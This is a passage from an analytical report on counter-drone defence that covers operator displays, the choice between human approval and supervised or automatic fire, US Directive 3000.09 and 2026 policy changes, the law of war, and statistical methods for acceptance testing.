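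The image should be the actual camera frame, with the detector's box drawn so that it doesn't cover the drone. It also needs a timestamp, because a drone flying at 50 metres per second will have moved 100 metres since a two-second-old frame was captured. Doroftei and colleagues suggest fading stale tracks on the map and providing a replay of the last 15 to 30 seconds. If the camera isn't yet pointing at the drone, selecting the track should turn the camera towards it.

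The operator also needs evidence that the machine hasn't already used to produce its label. Suppose the screen shows a camera image beside a combined score of 97%, most of which came from the same image. An operator who treats the two as separate reasons to fire has counted the image twice, a mistake fusion software can also make. Small bars showing each sensor's contribution to the score would make the overlap visible. They might show, for example, that the radar had detected no propellers and that the score came mostly from a blurred shape.

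The main display should show uncertainty, with separate values for classification (what the object is) and identification (whose it is). A label such as "drone 97%, owner unknown" alerts the operator that the drone could be a friendly infantry company's quadcopter, a possibility that "threat 97%" hides. Friendly flights and transponder replies should appear next to the track, along with the status of the equipment that supplies them. Without that status, the operator can't tell whether an empty list means that no friendly aircraft are nearby or that the data link has failed.

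Refusing an engagement should take no more effort than approving one. Doroftei and colleagues call for keyboard shortcuts to acknowledge, track, verify and escalate, but their checklist has none for refusing. If approval takes one key and refusal takes three menus, an operator with 3.4 seconds can only approve or do nothing. After a refusal, the system should keep tracking the object so the operator can change the decision if new evidence arrives. It can prompt the operator for a reason afterwards.

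Some researchers want to slow the operator down on purpose. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, discuss design tools that prompt people to question a recommendation before deferring to it. One simple method, used in the aircraft experiments, is to ask for the person's own answer before showing the machine's. An operator with 34 seconds could do this, but with 3.4 seconds it would use up most of the time, and the unit would do better to train people this way between attacks.

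Counter-drone operators may have to follow a map, radar, video, radio signals, alerts and voice messages at once, and tasks that use the same sense interfere with each other. An operator watching video will therefore notice a spoken or other audible alert more easily than another flashing symbol. Doroftei and colleagues also recommend grouping alerts about the same track and clustering low-priority tracks when the screen fills up.

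One proposal is to time the delay from an alert to its acknowledgement, from selecting a track to having the camera on it, and from the alert to a verified decision. A unit could then use these measurements in its time budget instead of invented numbers.

### The case for approving each engagement

The best argument for having an operator approve each engagement is that identification depends on information the software may never receive. An operator may know that a patrol launched a drone five minutes ago, or be able to ask. An operator can also recognise that a situation is strange, such as when an apparent attack begins just as friendly aircraft return.

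The operator's check doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose the software recommends firing at 100 tracks, of which 90 are hostile drones and 10 are friendly or harmless. An operator refuses 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations, but also refuses 5% of the right ones and so misses 4 or 5 hostile drones. At the airbase in the earlier threshold example, a wrongful shot was nine times as harmful as a missed drone, so the operator prevents harm equal to 72 missed drones and causes harm equal to 4 or 5. Even an operator who caught only one of the 10 wrong recommendations, and still refused 5% of the right ones, would prevent more harm than they caused.

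For soldiers in a trench with no friendly aircraft overhead, the answer could be the reverse. If a missed drone is 99 times as harmful as a wasted burst of fire, preventing eight bad shots avoids less than a tenth of the harm done by one missed drone. The operator would do far more harm by wrongly sparing 4 or 5 drones.

Approval fits comfortably within the 34-second budget for one drone. The gun's 9 seconds are within the 7 to 10 seconds that participants had in the aircraft experiments. Those participants saw much clearer features than a few grey pixels, and many still answered wrongly. Approval at that speed is a real check only if friendly flights are already on the screen, because the operator has no time to make a phone call.

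Commercial pressure may weaken the arrangement. Ukrainian developers and commanders stress that a human confirms the kill, but the trade publication DroneXL (2026) reports that they admit this is now an ethical choice rather than a technical requirement. A software update could remove the confirmation step.

### The case for supervised automatic fire

Under supervised automatic fire, a commander can decide carefully, before an attack, what the weapon may shoot at. The commander might set an area, a range of speeds and heights, a direction of approach, a time period and a maximum number of shots. The operator then watches for exceptions. CSIS argues that people should move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" because operators won't be able to keep up with the volume of data and the pace of decisions.

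Supervision doesn't give the operator more time, though. Someone watching ten engagements still has 3.4 seconds for each. If time runs out before anyone has checked a drone, it gets through under individual approval, but the weapon shoots at it under supervised fire. Supervised fire is therefore an improvement if nearly everything within the limits is hostile, but dangerous otherwise.

The operator also needs enough time to veto a shot. Even with a stop button, there is no time to object if the gun fires as soon as it has aimed. The software could use 5 of the gun's 9 available seconds to show the operator its intended target before firing. It could skip this delay when the drone is too close for the gun to get another chance to fire. The stop control should act directly on the weapon, because the Gettysburg's strike group took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire.

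The experiments support this arrangement less than they support individual approval. Their participants had to respond to every aircraft, so they were paying attention when they received wrong advice. A supervisor may have nothing to do for hours and must then notice one wrong target among many right ones. A person who only presses a confirm button may have the same difficulty, but the system waits for an answer.

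An intermediate option is for the operator to approve engaging a group of tracks at once. If ten tracks approach in formation from enemy territory, the operator could spend all 34 seconds deciding whether the formation is hostile. The software would then assign the interceptors and drop any track that leaves the group or returns a friendly signal. This would work badly against drones that arrive separately from several directions.

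### The case for fully automatic fire against saturation

In a large enough attack, one operator cannot approve each engagement in time. If a proper check takes 8 seconds, the operator can complete four in the 34 seconds available. In an attack by ten drones, the other six would reach the base before anyone had decided whether to engage them. With 20 drones, the operator would have 1.7 seconds for each, so even a veto would be nearly meaningless. If the commander has cleared friendly aircraft from the area, a machine that engages all 20 could save lives at little risk.

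Some evidence suggests that the coordination is feasible. Unmanned Airspace's *Fortem completes autonomous drone swarm intercept* describes a company test in which one program directed five interceptor drones to capture five incoming drones with no human involvement. The targets flew pre-programmed routes, and the report mentions no birds or friendly drones among them. The test is therefore better evidence that the program can plan interceptions than that it can choose the right targets.

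Bower and Martire are much more sceptical. They call automatic interception at the push of a button "economically and operationally divorced from reality", because it needs expensive sensors and computers and relies on unreliable AI models. Ukraine's turrets suggest that this is too pessimistic for short-range guns, which stay on the ground and can reuse their cameras and computers, whereas an interceptor drone may lose its equipment on every flight. Bower and Martire also note that radio congestion allows only about six to eight manual interceptors to fly in one area. A crew therefore couldn't send ten at once, even if it approved every target instantly. Interceptors that finish their approach without a video link would ease that limit, whether the operator or the machine approves the target.

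The strongest objection is that turrets running the same model can all make the same mistake at once, which separate crews are less likely to do. Small Wars Journal compares today's systems with the Patriot battery of 2003 and warns that an identification failure would now repeat at every site running the same model. If an update causes the detector to mistake a new friendly drone for a Shahed, all the turrets will shoot at it until someone intervenes.

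Limits on when the software may fire can reduce the harm from mistakes such as shooting down friendly aircraft. A base might accept losing one of its own quadcopters to stop 20 attack drones, but not a helicopter. The software could block fire at anything the camera and radar measure as larger than the expected drones, or block all fire when the camera has no clear view. Neither rule requires the software to establish who owns a small drone, which it often can't do.

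A base could require an operator to approve each engagement when up to four drones arrive at once, and allow automatic fire when more do. A person should authorize the switch to automatic fire, because an opponent could otherwise trigger it with a few cheap decoys while friendly aircraft were landing. That person can decide once for the whole attack, after checking that the airspace is clear, and can use the minutes of warning from a distant radar instead of the last 34 seconds.

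## Rules and authority to engage

US forces do not need approval from the Pentagon's most senior officials to defend a base with guns that fire automatically at a mass of incoming drones, as long as an operator can stop the guns. The armed service that fields the guns must still test them, have lawyers review them and train the operators. These rules come from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers non-lethal as well as lethal force and so applies to jammers too.

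### How the directive classifies weapons

The directive's categories depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous one that the operator can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service primer *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) matches these categories to the phrases "human out of the loop", "human on the loop" and "human in the loop", respectively.

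The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot, provided the operator decides which targets to engage. A turret with a confirm button would therefore usually count as semi-autonomous.

A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific target group, but a type of target, such as one model of tank, does not. So an operator who approves fire at ten drones approaching in formation is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator sets the same gun to shoot at every Shahed drone, it is an autonomous weapon.

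This distinction becomes less clear when a group breaks up. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, it is uncertain whether the swarm may search for them one by one. The problem is easier for a counter-drone gun, because its radar might track each drone continuously from the moment of approval. But if the software loses a track and picks up another nearby, it is arguably selecting a new target.

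The category also depends on how a force uses the weapon. Just Security cites the Altius drone, whose maker, Anduril, says it can carry out a whole mission by itself, although an operator reportedly makes the final decision to attack. If a software update let a semi-autonomous turret fire without confirmation, the turret would become an autonomous weapon under the directive, and the service would have to check again whether it needed senior approval.

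CSIS proposes that the directive treat target-selecting software as a weapon system in its own right. That would suit a base where one program assigns targets to a dozen guns, because officials who review each gun separately could approve all twelve without examining the program.

### Which counter-drone systems avoid senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

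The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that engage "materiel targets for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". "Materiel" means equipment, not people. The weapon must defend either "installations with personnel" or "platforms with onboard personnel", such as ships and crewed vehicles. A single fast drone could qualify as a time-critical attack, so the exemption isn't limited to swarms. The weapon doesn't have to be on the base it defends, because the wording includes networked defence from elsewhere.

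Other exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. This is how they would probably apply to counter-drone systems:

| System | Senior review needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gun that fires only at targets an operator has selected | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised automatic gun at a staffed airbase | No | Defends an installation with personnel |
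| Supervised automatic gun on a crewed vehicle | No | Defends a platform with people on board |
| Jammer that selects drones by itself | Probably not | Non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| Supervised automatic gun at an unstaffed radar site | Probably | No personnel at the site |
| Interceptor drones that hunt far from any base | Probably | Hard to call local defence |
| Automatic gun that fires before anyone can stop it | Yes | Not really operator-supervised |

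A gun sold as supervised could belong in the last row of the table. A stop button doesn't meet the definition of supervised if the operator has no time to press it, as could happen in the 20-drone attack in the previous section.

The exemption depends on how the force intends to use the weapon. A gun bought to shoot at drones remains exempt even though it might hit a helicopter by mistake. In a full review, the officials must verify before development that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for "risks to non-targets". They don't check this for an exempt gun, even though it endangers crewed aircraft near an airbase. The service that buys the gun would be wise to check for these risks in its own review.

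Pentagon acquisition rules must require each programme to document why a weapon is exempt from senior review, before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for a weapon that isn't exempt if there is an urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires that Congress be notified of any such waiver. The waiver doesn't cover the testing requirement, which is in a separate part of the directive.

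### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Every weapon under the directive, exempt or not, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons, situations and functions of the same weapon. People must make the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to control it manually. A commander who allows automatic fire for half an hour, in one sector and below a set height, could therefore meet the standard.

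This flexibility makes sense because soldiers in a trench need different arrangements from a crew beside a busy runway. But a buyer can't work out from the standard how many seconds an operator should have, and a critic would struggle to prove that a weapon breaches it.

The Department of Defense's more specific requirements are easier to check. Trained operators must be able to understand the display easily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A counter-drone screen that doesn't show when its friendly-aircraft data link has failed would probably not meet the requirement to show system status.

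### The duty to test

The military must test the hardware and software of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however it buys the weapon. It must test them in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or request more input from the operator.

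The duty continues after the weapon enters service. Later changes need further testing to confirm that they haven't weakened critical safety features, and the military must watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more tests. Retraining a vision detector clearly calls for new tests. Moving it from a harbour to a city, or giving it a new thermal camera, probably should too, given how much both affected the German test results.

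The directive aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and its definition of failure makes clear that a system can't meet this aim by never firing. This resembles the cost rule for alarm thresholds, but the directive gives no figures, so someone in the programme still has to decide how many wrongful shots are acceptable. The definition also lists decoys and jamming among the possible causes of failure, so a supplier can't exclude errors caused by an opponent from the tests.

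### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed AI adoption, and argues that competitors are using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The memorandum also calls for rigorous testing and reliable, controllable AI, so it isn't an order to remove the checks.

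The 90 days ended on 3 September. The department does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version, though an unpublished revision could exist. By law, the secretary must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain why it was made.

A week after the order, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned in a letter released by the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that such an incident might lead an ally to stop US forces from using its bases or airspace, and that this would give an adversary a reason to cause an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. He asked for answers to six questions by 26 June, including how the department would prevent friendly fire and whether it had briefed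 allies on autonomous weapons in their territory.

The friendly-fire losses over the Red Sea and Kuwait show that the danger is real, but not that autonomy would make it worse, because people decided to fire in those cases. Gallego's point about provocation is stronger for counter-drone systems than for most weapons, because an opponent can send cheap decoys at a base and watch how its guns respond.

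The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the annual defence bill would write the existing review process into law while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Congress could still change or remove any of these provisions before passing the bill.

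The records and the repository would be the most useful additions for counter-drone crews. If the laser system near El Paso had saved its camera frames and the crew had recorded the reason for its decision, investigators could have established whether the object was a balloon. Near misses matter even more for measuring reliability, because casualty reports won't include what a crew learns from almost firing at a friendly aircraft.

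### Faster approval and the checks it might remove

*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 28 September in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pressed officials to speed up safety reviews and radio-frequency approvals for counter-drone equipment. The memo also calls for a single process to cut security approval for tested software from months to days or weeks. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work, will keep a shared collection of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures.

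Under a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, senior officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that completed legal reviews will now go through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. The correction also removes a sentence about that counsel helping to coordinate a fielding review. The changes to legal review affect who handles the paperwork, and Vincent doesn't report that the review itself has ended.

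There is a strong case for speed. In January 2026, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General sent Hegseth an advisory titled *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. Drones also change quickly. If a detector can't find a new jet-powered model and approval for the corrected version takes six months, the base is undefended against that model during that time.

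The new record covers only one of the two possible errors. An official who holds back a jammer to check its effect on aircraft will have to report the delay, but Vincent mentions no duty to record the risk of approving something too soon.

In a hypothetical case, a base suffers one damaging drone attack a year, and a new system would stop half of such attacks. Delaying the system by 60 days for a review would allow, on average, 60/365 × 0.5, or about 0.08, extra attacks. If one review in 20 finds a fault that would have destroyed a friendly aircraft, each review saves an average of 0.05 aircraft. The review is worth doing if losing an aircraft is more than about 1.6 times as bad as suffering an attack. If the reviewers can do the same work in 14 days, that threshold drops to about 0.4.

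Officials could shorten the review without making faults harder to find. Sharing hazard assessments could spare one service from repeating another's tests, and handling radio-frequency requests faster would cut waiting. Skipping the trial in which a helicopter flies past the gun would also save time, but it could remove most of the review's benefit.

Existing checks already appear to be under strain. A congressional watchdog reported in October that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the department's operational testing office by two-thirds. Both the directive and the Senate draft rely on that office to judge whether weapons work in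 realistic conditions.

### Authority over American airspace

Domestic law governs the use of force against drones in the United States. Section 130i of Title 10 of the US Code covers the protection of certain military facilities. The memo that set up the task force cites this section, according to the text reproduced by Small Wars Journal. In December 2025 the Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War, replaced about ten older memos with a single policy. The department's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* states that commanders have discretion to defend the airspace over their bases against all kinds of drone threats.

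Even when a commander has the authority to shoot down a drone, doing so can endanger others using the airspace around the base. Five departments (Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice) announced an agreement to address this risk in November 2026. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will quickly assess the safety of proposed counter-drone systems, share data on any unsafe conditions and recommend ways to reduce the risk. If the FAA thinks more protection is necessary, it can take its own measures, including closing airspace.

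The agreement builds on a flight restriction along the southern border and a completed safety assessment of the military's high-energy laser, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026). It addresses a failure in the El Paso case, where the FAA didn't know about the laser in advance. But the departments haven't published the text, so outsiders can't tell whether a crew must warn the FAA before each use, or whether the FAA can block a system it considers unsafe.

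An FAA assessment can establish how far away a laser could dazzle a pilot or how a jammer affects satellite navigation, but not who owns the drone a crew is facing. Closing airspace helps a little with identification because fewer legitimate aircraft remain among the unknown tracks, but airlines, medical flights and others have to stay out.

### The law of war when the target has no crew

In an armed conflict, the law of war applies as well. Its main rules on targeting are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but accepts the basic principles. The protocol's definition of an attack includes violence used in defence, so shooting down an incoming drone is an attack in the legal sense.

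The principle of distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An enemy attack drone is plainly a military objective, and nobody is on board. A journalist's or farmer's quadcopter is normally a civilian object, even if the enemy flies the same model, so identifying drones is a legal problem as well as a technical one.

The rule of distinction doesn't protect a force's own aircraft, so a crew that mistakes a friendly jet for a missile may break its orders or safety rules without breaking that rule. The directive covers this mistake, because its definition of an unintended engagement includes force against anyone or anything the commander didn't mean to target.

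The duty to take precautions is probably the most important rule for a counter-drone crew. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military. What is feasible depends on the time and equipment available. A crew with a camera, a flight list and half a minute can check far more than a crew with nine seconds and no camera, so buying better sensors may raise the legal standard the crew must meet.

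The law sets no minimum probability for identifying a target. Suppose a track is 98% likely to be an attack drone. If the other 2% is the chance that it is a bird, firing puts no passengers at risk. If it is the chance that the track is an airliner carrying 150 people, the expected loss from firing is three lives. A reasonable commander would want much more evidence in the second case, although the detector's score is the same. A single alarm threshold for the whole sky can't account for this difference, but software could use a higher threshold near an air route.

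Under the rule of proportionality, a commander may not fire on a lawful target if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. For a drone over a town, the expected harm includes harm from falling wreckage, stray bullets and the drone's own warhead. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 500 metres in ten seconds, so if the commander waits briefly before firing, the drone might fall in a field instead of a street, but the last chance to stop it might also be lost.

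When a system fires automatically, the limits a commander sets beforehand become part of the legal precautions, so the commander needs to know which aircraft and people could fall within them. Someone must also be able to suspend fire if a rescue helicopter appears.

The US government has argued that automation can help forces comply. According to a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, automated identification and tracking could make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. That is plausible for a gun that calculates where its bullets will land, but less convincing for identification, because the missing information is often about ownership and intent.

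### The UN talks and British policy

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a definition. About 30 countries have called for a ban, which the United States doesn't support. The Congressional Research Service reports that the talks began as informal meetings and moved to a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2017, which has considered political declarations and proposals for regulation. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

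The talks have not yet affected buyers of counter-drone systems, but an agreed definition of autonomous weapons could. A rule covering every weapon that selects and engages targets by itself would include a supervised gun that shoots only at drones. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest by type of target, place, duration and human supervision. Many base-defence guns could probably operate within such restrictions, but guns that protect cities might have trouble meeting limits on use near civilians.

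Britain's stated policy is close to the American one in practice. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 UK Ministry of Defence paper, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits beforehand. The ministry rules out weapons that lack such involvement, whereas US policy doesn't prohibit any level of autonomy as such. A British commander could still allow supervised automatic fire in a cleared area during a massed attack but, like an American one, would find it hard to show that the human involvement was enough.

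## Testing before acceptance and checking after fielding

Data sheets for counter-drone systems generally omit the weather in which the manufacturer tested the system, according to CEN's *Unmanned aircraft systems* (CWA 18150, 2024). The document sets out a European test method developed by COURAGEOUS, an EU-funded project involving security agencies, research institutes and Interpol. CEN, a European standards body, published the method as a workshop agreement, which ranks below a full standard.

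The method covers detection, tracking and classification (which CEN calls identification), but not effectors. Its ten scenarios are all set at civil sites, such as a prison, an airport and a stadium. A military buyer can use most of the procedure but has to write new scenarios.

### Writing down the conditions and the pass marks

An evaluator should first write down where, when and against what the system must work. For the airbase in earlier examples, that might mean quadcopters flying at 20 metres per second and attack drones at 50, by day and night, in visibility down to 2 km, with sky or hangars behind them. There might also be about 2,000 other tracks a day.

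The evaluator then has to define a successful detection. Russell, Kouhestani and colleagues (2020), in *Development Of Metrics And Requirements To Enable Down-selection And Evaluation*, recommend working backwards from the point where the system must stop the drone. In their example, a drone carrying explosives flies at 290 miles an hour (130 metres per second), and the defenders must stop it at least 1,850 feet (564 m) from people. If the system needs 20 seconds to detect, classify and stop the drone, the first detection must come at about 3.2 km. A system that first detects the drone at 2 km fails the trial, even though its log records a detection.

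The buyer and supplier should agree on the pass marks before the first flight. Otherwise, they can end up arguing over whether the wind or the pilot caused each miss. They should also agree on what makes a trial void, such as a failed position logger on the drone, and fix the alarm threshold for the whole test. A supplier who lowers the threshold for the drone flights and raises it for the false alarm count could pass both tests with a system that can't meet both pass marks at the same threshold.

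CEN converts each measurement to a score between 0 and 1, then combines the scores using weights chosen by the user. The combined score helps rank products, but it can hide a serious weakness. A system that scores 0.95 for detection, 0.95 for tracking and 0.4 for classification averages 0.77, so acceptance testing needs a separate pass mark for each measure.

### Choosing the targets, the site and the camera

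CEN's list of possible trials includes flights near warm objects, over water and beside glass buildings, where the system might report a reflection as a second drone. The list also includes having a falconer fly a bird through the test area. An airbase should add balloons, helicopters and its own drones. For each drone, CEN records properties that affect the sensors, including its size, its shade of grey and how much heat its surface gives off.

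The buyer should choose the target drones for an acceptance test. The Government of Canada's *Counter Unmanned Aerial Systems (CUAS) 2024 Test Plan Template* asks participating companies which types of target drone they want and how many. That suits a trial meant to help companies learn, but in an acceptance test it would let the supplier avoid difficult drones.

Detectors can do much worse at a new site or with a different camera. The supplier should therefore list every site and camera used in training, and the buyer should test with a site and a camera not on the list. If the supplier trained the detector on recordings from the base, the buyer should test it there against different backgrounds and preferably in another season. CEN notes that leaves on trees can affect the results.

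The list should include the camera's processing settings. Lenhard and colleagues point out that differences in processing between training and use, such as a new colour mapping, can reduce performance. They also note that thermal cameras periodically close a shutter to correct the sensor, which briefly interrupts the picture. The evaluator should check what happens to a track during that interruption.

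CEN recommends putting the same model of satellite-positioning logger on every drone and synchronising all the clocks, so that evaluators know where the drones really were. If a drone is flying at 50 metres per second, a one-second clock error puts its recorded position 50 metres from its true one, and the evaluator might blame the system for an error in the test.

### Testing the parts, then the whole system

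Russell and colleagues calculate the probability of detection as

probability of detection = probability that a sensor raises an alarm × probability of correctly assessing its cause

If the radar reports 97% of drones and the camera confirms 97% of those, the whole system misses about 6%. It would fail a 5% limit on misses, even though the radar and the camera would each pass when tested separately.

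Testing the components before the whole system helps to locate faults. CEN treats the system as a black box and measures only its outputs, so testers may not be able to tell whether a missed drone resulted from a late radar report, a badly aimed camera or a weak detector. The buyer should therefore require the supplier to export the radar cues, camera directions and image scores. *An Objective-Driven Test Method for Comparative Performance Evaluation of Commercial DTI Solutions* (2024) reports that its method could score both components and whole systems in operational trials.

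CEN allows tests with or without an operator, and running both shows how much the operator changes the result. The operators should be the people who will use the system, working a full shift without knowing when drones will come. The evaluator can insert wrong labels and friendly drones, then count how many mistakes the operators catch and measure how long they take to catch them.

A red team, a group that plays the opponent, should then try to defeat the system, changing tactics as it learns what works. In the COURAGEOUS trials, police units flew their own unannounced routes in addition to the scripted flights. The evaluator should report the red team's results separately because a red team deliberately looks for the worst conditions. Ten misses from exploiting the same weakness can't be used to estimate the average miss rate, but even one is enough reason to fix the weakness or restrict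 the system.

### How many flights are enough

Suppose the system detects the drone in every one of n independent trials. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the evaluator needs enough trials to make this chance less than 5% when p is 5%:

0.95ⁿ < 0.05

The smallest whole number that works is 59. After one miss in 59 trials, the evaluator can only say that the miss rate is below about 7.8%, so the system fails. The evaluator can't simply fly again until the system passes, because even a poor system will eventually have a lucky run. A test that permits misses has to be longer from the start:

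| Misses allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 2% | Chance of passing if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 63% | 93% |

The 59-trial test is the cheapest, but it would reject a system with a true miss rate of 1% almost half the time, so a supplier with a good product should prefer the longer tests.

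These numbers apply to one set of conditions. If the evaluator divides 60 flights equally between day and night and between sky and buildings, each of the four combinations gets only 15. Even with no misses, the miss rate at night in front of buildings could still be as high as 18%. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% in all four combinations requires at least 236 flights, or about 39 hours of flying at ten minutes each.

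Small tests are common. In a test plan from EPRI, a US research institute for the electricity industry, each of two drones makes the same flight five times. Ten successes in ten flights would show only that the miss rate is below 26%. For one drone alone, five successes in five flights would show only that it is below 45%. Tests this small can't confirm that a system works well, though they can reveal one that hardly works.

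### Why frames are not trials

A two-minute flight recorded at 25 frames a second produces 3,000 frames, but they all show the same drone on the same day against much the same background. If the detector marks the drone in every frame, the flight provides roughly one successful trial as evidence about other flights, and one success is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%. An evaluator who counted each frame as a separate trial would get a miss rate below 0.1% from the formula.

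*Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025), an overview of the COURAGEOUS method, counts correct detections by how long a track matches a real drone. This is a good way to measure how much of a flight the system followed, but longer tracking doesn't add to the number of flights tested.

Separate flights aren't always independent. Twenty flights along one route in one afternoon share the same light, wind and background. The evaluator should vary the drone, direction, height and time of day, spread the flights over several days, and randomize their order so that the hardest flights don't all happen in the best weather.

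### Counting false alarms

If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of one a day, the chance of having none in T days is e⁻ᵀ, which falls to 5% at about three days. So three days without a false alarm show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one a day. If there is one false alarm, the test must last 4.7 days to support the same claim, and with two it must last 6.3 days. The evaluator must choose the length before the test starts.

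To rule out a given false alarm rate, an evaluator has to observe the system without a false alarm for a period of about three divided by that rate. Showing that it makes fewer than one wrong recommendation to fire per month would take three months, and showing fewer than one per year would take three years. The evaluator can shorten the test by bringing in more birds, balloons and friendly aircraft, but then has to multiply the resulting rate per object by the number of such objects that normally appear near the base.

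The three-day calculation also assumes that those days are typical, which they often aren't, because birds migrate and weather changes. *A Graded Approach to the Testing and Evaluation* (Kouhestani, Birch and colleagues, 2017), from the US laboratory Sandia, describes a scheme with nine levels of testing. At the fifth level, false alarm testing lasts less than two months. At the sixth, it takes six months in surroundings similar to those where the system will work, and the higher levels take longer. Final certification adds a 72-hour operational test and a 30-day run to find early equipment failures.

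An evaluator must check how each test defines the false alarm rate. Russell and colleagues count alarms per day while no drones are flying, and separate "nuisance" alarms, which have a known cause such as a bird, from "false" alarms, which have no known cause. CEN uses the term for the false discovery rate, the share of all alarms that are wrong, which depends on how many drones the red team flies. If a system detects 57 of 60 test drones and raises 20 false alarms in a day, 26% of its alarms are wrong. With the same 20 false alarms on the airbase's quiet day, the figure is 91%.

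### What official trials have published

Organisers of official trials have published far more about their methods than about how well the systems performed. COURAGEOUS held trials in Greece, Belgium and Spain, and the 2025 overview concludes that the method could distinguish between systems, but there appear to be no public scores for individual products. The overview adds that earlier trials by police and other agencies were expensive and that their results didn't transfer easily to other places. CEN cites an Interpol exercise report as a model for dividing roles within a test team.

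NATO (2023) reports that its September 2023 exercise in the Netherlands involved more than 300 participants and live tests of about 70 systems and technologies. The exercise mainly tested whether products could work together, and a system that exchanges messages perfectly can still classify a bird as a drone.

In March 2026 the Pentagon's counter-drone task force announced common guidelines for testing systems that counter small drones. Every evaluation must record the same core performance data, according to Smith's *JIATF-401 Adopts Standard Testing Guidelines for Counter-Drone Tech* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported at the time that only a summary was public, but the task force has since released the full unclassified version, according to the Department of War's *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria to Inform Future Demonstrations* (2026).

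US forces first used the guidelines at Project Flytrap 5.0, an exercise in Lithuania, and shared the data with all the armed services and the other agencies in the task force (Department of War, 2026). Unmanned Airspace reports that there were more than 20 systems at the exercise. No miss rates or false alarm rates from it appear to be public. A buyer inside the US government may be able to obtain them, but an outside buyer will probably have to ask the supplier.

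In *Assuring trustworthy computer vision for rapid counter-drone system testing and deployment*, Anaudov, Chua and colleagues propose that defence organisations test the vision detector itself by building private reference datasets, defining which targets are hard to detect, and using checklists with clear criteria for whether to deploy a model. They argue that public benchmarks often have little relevance to a particular counter-drone task. The results reported earlier support that argument, though the framework comes from Resaro, which sells AI testing. A private dataset makes it quick to compare detectors, but it can't show whether a radar will point the camera at the drone, so it doesn't replace flight trials.

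### When to switch off automatic functions

Passing the test supports automatic operation only in the conditions tested. The acceptance report should therefore list the conditions in which the system must stop firing or jamming automatically and return to approval by an operator:

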